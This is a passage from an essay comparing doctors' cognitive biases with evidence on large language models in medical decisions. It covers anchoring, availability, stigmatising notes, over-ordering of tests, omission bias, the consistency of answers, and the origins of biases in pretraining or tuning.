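In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic report finding an expectation of this kind inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but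 the researchers found activity inside the model that represented it and made the answer "visual disturbances" more likely. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

This resembles what Lubarsky and colleagues describe in doctors, where a few findings activate a script and the script determines the next question. But it is one case in one model, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

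Models may also fill slots with typical values. GPT-4 mentioned mild kidney disease in Goh and colleagues' case of a 72-year-old woman, although the case did not include it. Kidney disease is common in people with diabetes and high blood pressure, so this error resembles that of the diagnosticians who "recognised" typical symptoms they had never read. A single error could have other causes. A better test would have a model summarise many cases that each leave out one typical finding, and count how often the summary includes it.

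There is even less evidence that models have management scripts. A good management script includes open questions for the patient as well as a list of treatments, and nobody has traced anything like that inside a model the way Lindsey and colleagues did for pre-eclampsia.

### One added sentence

Most tests of bias in medical models give a model the same case twice, adding one sentence the second time that should not change the answer. The researchers then calculate:

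effect of the sentence = accuracy on the original cases − accuracy on the altered cases

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, applied this method to 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They wrote seven sentences, each modelled on a bias known in doctors and naming a wrong answer. GPT-4, the best of the six models, answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and lost about 5 percentage points on average when the researchers added one of these sentences. Meta's Llama 2 lost about 20 points. The table gives the average fall in accuracy across models for four of the sentences.

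| What the added sentence claimed about the wrong answer | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most colleagues believe it | 24.9% |
| Doctors most often make this diagnosis in such cases | 18.2% |
| The model recently made this diagnosis in a similar patient | 12.9% |
| The model was previously confident of it | 8.1% |

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Most doctors' conclusions about such cases are real evidence, and a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong should give them some weight. One recent patient is much weaker evidence, and the sentence about that patient had a smaller effect. The models were trusting false information, as the physicians in Qazi's trial did when ChatGPT gave them wrong diagnoses.

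The method also doesn't distinguish a model that adopts the suggested answer from one that the extra sentence merely confuses. If a model gets 73 of 100 questions right without the sentence and 68 with it, the five new errors might all match the suggested answer, or none might. Only errors that match would be evidence of the intended bias, so researchers should count how often the wrong answers are the suggested one.

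Schmidgall and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. A short warning about the bias raised most models' scores by a few points. When the prompt contained an example of a biased answer and an example of a correct one, GPT-4 averaged 75.2% on the altered questions, higher than its score on the originals. The examples may have helped it with exam questions in general. All these models are now very old. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the models were more easily misled than doctors.

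Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, later tested models on 21 complex HIV cases from the US medical licensing exam, rewritten as open-ended questions. They added a sentence to each question mentioning a recent patient, a common diagnosis or the usual practice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer that experts had checked. Several models' scores fell by 0.04 to 0.32 points, at most about 6% of the scale.

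The medical model Meditron 3 gave one answer that looks very much like a doctor's reaction to a complication. After reading an added sentence saying it had recently prescribed a treatment that caused pancreatitis, it wrongly named pancreatitis as the main side effect of the treatment in the case. Yet Meditron 3 had the smallest average fall in performance of all the models. In another case, the added sentence mentioned a recent patient with lung cancer. The model NVLM-D then no longer gave the right diagnosis, but it did not suggest lung cancer either, which looks more like confusion than availability bias.

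Models also differ from doctors in how a recent case can affect their decisions. The Ontario doctors who prescribed less warfarin remembered a patient's bleed for months. An LLM normally starts each conversation without any memory of the last patient, so that patient's complication can affect the next plan only if it appears in the text the model is given. Recent cases could have more influence as hospitals give models access to long records or let them keep notes between patients.

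The evidence on anchoring in AI models is mixed. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. All of them read invented reports on people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia, and decided whether each person needed constant or long-term care under Polish disability rules. Some reports came in two versions, one with the person's difficulties concentrated at the beginning and one with them spread evenly. Other reports came in versions that differed only in whether the person looked upset in the photograph. Neither change had a significant effect on the clinicians or the models.

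With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence of how models compare with biased people, because these clinicians showed no measurable bias. Both groups shared a different fault, as their ratings of how well a person functioned were not significantly associated with their decisions about whether that person needed care. Like the physicians, the models interpreted "basic life needs" mainly as survival and self-care, and paid less attention to communication and social life than the psychologists did.

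*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on real emergency visits for chest pain and describes errors in which they gave one striking finding more weight than the patient's history and the trend in the results. Emergency physicians would normally start from the history and revise their view as results came in. These descriptions of particular errors don't show how common the problem is.

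Outside medicine, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 types of everyday decision, in many wordings. In one, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but "success" sounds better than "mortality". Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers were consistent with a bias. Larger models and more detailed prompts generally gave less biased answers. The researchers did not put the same questions to people, so the results don't show whether models are more biased than humans.

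### When the notes doubt the patient

Doctors often read colleagues' notes about a patient, and some contain stigmatising language. In earlier experiments, physicians who read such notes chose less intensive treatment than those who read neutral ones. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether AI models do the same. They wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain), obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then introduced up to 21 wording changes that expressed doubt, blamed the patient or disparaged them, and left vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version was "insisting" on it in the altered one.

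Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatments for each patient. The least intensive choice scored 0, the two in between scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100. For the patient with sickle cell disease, the choices ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a high dose of a strong opioid.

All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the case contained stigmatising language. A single such sentence had a measurable effect, and adding more increased it. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms reduced treatment most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no confirming blood test or scan, so a model has little evidence to weigh against the doubt. The models also rated the patients on a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions such as how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort. These ratings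 worsened for every model and every condition, even where the treatment hardly changed.

The most intensive treatment isn't always best, so a lower score doesn't prove worse care. But the models chose differently for patients with the same measurements, the kind of inconsistency Tversky and Kahneman relied on. A fair objection is that some of the wording carried information. "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" describes more drug use than "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and a careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading it. The objection is weaker for a word like "insisting", though that too may indicate that a colleague who met the patient had doubts.

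The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum. When they raised it to the maximum for the most biased model in each condition, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Having the model rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding worked less well. This fits the mixed results of teaching doctors about bias, since a doctor or model that does not notice the slant in a note cannot remove it.

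Huang and colleagues also varied each patient's name, age, sex and race, and found that these mattered far less than the wording of the notes. An earlier study, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025), found large effects from demographic and social labels. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's social or demographic group. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having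 low or middle incomes.

Both results may be right. Huang and colleagues tested newer models, and their labels did not include income or homelessness. Some labels are also legitimate reasons to change a plan. A doctor could justify keeping a homeless patient in overnight because they have nowhere to rest, but could not justify ordering a scan because a patient is rich.

### Doing too little and doing too much

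*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for omission bias by giving several LLMs and a representative sample of 285 Americans a set of dilemmas. In dilemmas that set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most models were also more likely to answer "no" than "yes", so rewording a question so that "no" meant acting could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias towards "no". Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

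In medicine, models order a lot, although the same bias would be expected to make them hold back treatment. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel led the study, published in NEJM AI, in which AI plans cost $314 a visit and physicians' plans cost $97. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that $314 is the average for 20 general-purpose models, whose individual averages ranged from $209 to $599. Tests accounted for $176 of the AI figure and $71 of the physicians'. At visits where the physician had ordered no tests, the models added some between 45% and 79% of the time. Typical additions were a full blood count, a cholesterol test and a thyroid test. According to Stanford Health Policy, AI systems built for medicine were no more restrained than the general ones.

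The two findings are easier to reconcile with the formula for *w*, the number of prevented harms that a decision-maker counts as equal to one harm caused by treatment. Suppose a set of blood tests prevents 2 serious harms in every 1,000 patients and causes 0.2, through false alarms and needless procedures. A decision-maker will order it if

2 > 0.2 × *w*, which means *w* < 10

The treatment in the earlier example prevented 20 strokes and caused 5 bleeds, so it was worth giving only if *w* was below 4. A model with a *w* of 5 would withhold the treatment but still order the blood tests, because the tests cause almost no harm and the formula doesn't include cost. This is only a possible explanation. To check it, researchers would have to give models treatment decisions with stated benefits and harms, and vary the numbers to find where the answer changes. They can't get *w* from dilemmas about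 moral rules.

Aran's team compares the extra orders to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from blame. Models don't face lawsuits, so their extra orders must have a different cause. The physicians had also examined their patients, and may have skipped a test because of information the model didn't have. Not all the additions were wasteful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out.

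The comparison also depends on which doctors the researchers choose. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, four emergency physicians in China worked through the chest pain cases in the same system as the models. Their costs, at $613, were higher than any model's, which the paper attributes to defensive habits in Chinese hospitals. They missed 33.6% of dangerous diagnoses, a lower rate than four of the models, but individual physicians' rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, a wider range than among the models. Four doctors using unfamiliar software are a poor sample of the profession, but their high costs suggest that a model's spending may look excessive or modest depending on the doctors it is compared with.

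Models can also recommend too little care. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that gives health advice to the public. In more than half of the emergency cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care immediately.

### Exaggerating what most doctors do

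Text prediction might produce another error that individual doctors do not make. Suppose 38% of doctors would discuss diet with a certain patient and 62% would not. A model that always gave the most common answer would never mention diet, so its answers would not reflect the disagreement among doctors.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, seven models and 137 US physicians rated how likely they would be to discuss each of about a dozen services, such as help with stopping smoking, with two patients. The models ranked the services much as the physicians did, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. When more than three-quarters of physicians favoured a service, or fewer than a quarter did, the models matched the majority view 94% of the time. The differences appeared where physicians were divided. In short visits, 38% of physicians would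 probably have discussed diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the physicians the models simulated.

Physicians already neglect this advice, considering how many years of life it can add, and the models exaggerated that error. The models that reason step by step resembled the physicians more closely than the others did (0.90 against 0.79), so extra reasoning did not move them away from physicians' habits. But the researchers had told the models to answer as physicians of a given age, sex and type of practice, using the guidelines of May 2017, so some of the resemblance comes from role-play. A model asked for the best plan might give more advice on diet.

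### The same question, five times

When a decision has no single right answer, advice may vary between models and between one model's attempts. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models about four such decisions, five times each, starting a new conversation every time. The table shows each model's most common answer.

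| Decision | Models in favour | Models against |
|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin has just fallen below the usual threshold | 4 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner two days after a bleeding ulcer | 3 | 3 |
| Send a pneumonia patient home despite a small rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble | 3 | 3 |
| Give a short-acting blood thinner around a procedure while the usual one is on hold | 1 | 5 |

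The models' disagreement over the blood thinner does not show a general preference for doing nothing. The models that would restart it stressed that the doctors had sealed the bleeding vessel, while the others stressed that the ulcer needed time to heal.

Individual models also gave different answers when asked about the same case more than once. Landon and colleagues measured consistency as the share of a model's five answers that matched its most common one. The lowest possible score is 60%, because at least three of five yes-or-no answers must be the same, and 6 of the 24 combinations of model and case scored that low. Coin tosses would average about 69%. The six models averaged 85% across all the cases, so their answers were far from random but less consistent than a doctor who asks only once would suppose.

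A model that picks at random between two equally good options does the patient no harm, but its answer can look more certain than it is. None of the models' answers mentioned that the decision was uncertain, and OpenEvidence, the model built for doctors, was the most consistent and the most definite in tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash also misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury every time it assessed the pneumonia case, which is an error rather than a defensible choice.

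The models often did not ask for more information, although a preference or a detail from the record could have settled the matter. The prompts encouraged this fault, because the researchers kept them to a few lines, asked for a decision and allowed no follow-up.

Landon and colleagues chose these decisions because doctors disagree about them too, but no doctors took part in the study. The preventive care study included both, and physicians' ratings varied about twice as much as a model's. This comparison favours the model because it sets 137 different doctors against one model answering 137 times. It would be fairer to compare differences between doctors with differences between models, and variation in one model's answers with variation in one doctor's answers on different days.

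Consistency also has a drawback. When doctors err in different directions, their errors partly cancel out across a health system, but if everyone consults the same model, it makes the same mistakes for every patient.

### Pretraining or later tuning

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In tuning, developers train it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. Either stage could introduce a bias. Published case reports might teach the model during pretraining that every symptom deserves a test, or raters might prefer longer, more thorough answers during tuning.

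Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases. They took models with different pretraining, finetuned each on the other's finetuning data and measured more than 30 biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their finetuning data. Repeating the finetuning with different random starting points changed the results somewhat, but less than pretraining did.

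Cheung and colleagues reached a different conclusion about omission bias and the tendency to answer "no". They compared models before and after the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that this tuning probably causes both biases. Both teams may be right, because Itzhak and colleagues compared one set of tuning data with another, which would not reveal an effect common to all such tuning. A general caution about causing harm, which developers deliberately encourage, could well be such an effect.

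Developers can correct a habit that comes from tuning by changing the ratings, but one that comes from pretraining may persist despite a good deal of later training. Nobody has yet traced the expensive treatment plans to either stage. Researchers could start by comparing the cost of the plans a model writes at successive points in its tuning. If the cost rises during tuning, the raters' preference for thoroughness is probably the cause.

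### Doctors' shortcuts and the evidence on models

The last column of the table compares models with doctors. "Untested" means that none of the studies described here tested the shortcut in models' treatment decisions.

| Doctors' shortcut | Evidence on models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Changing treatment after a recent complication | A sentence about a recent patient lowered accuracy, though only slightly in the HIV cases | Different: the case must be in the text |
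| Anchoring on an early or striking fact | Order had no significant effect on disability decisions, but single findings misled models in some chest pain cases | Unclear |
| Accepting an adviser's wrong answer | False claims about colleagues' opinions lowered accuracy more than any other sentence | Same |
| Choosing less treatment after reading stigmatising notes | All nine models did so | Same, though nobody has compared the size |
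| Preferring a treatment because of how the figures are worded | Common in smaller models on everyday questions | Untested |
| Omission bias | Stronger than in people in moral dilemmas | Untested |
| Ordering unnecessary tests | Plans cost 3.2 times as much as US physicians' plans, but less than those of four Chinese physicians | Stronger in ordinary visits |
| Neglecting advice on diet and exercise | 8.8% would discuss it, compared with 38% of physicians | Stronger |
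| Leaving treatment unchanged when results are above target | Some tests mentioned usual practice, but none followed a patient already on treatment | Untested |
| Choosing differently when there are more options | None | Untested |
| Treating a patient differently just after an 80th birthday | None | Untested |
| Prescribing more antibiotics late in a session | Models have no shift to finish or waiting room to clear | Different: no equivalent |
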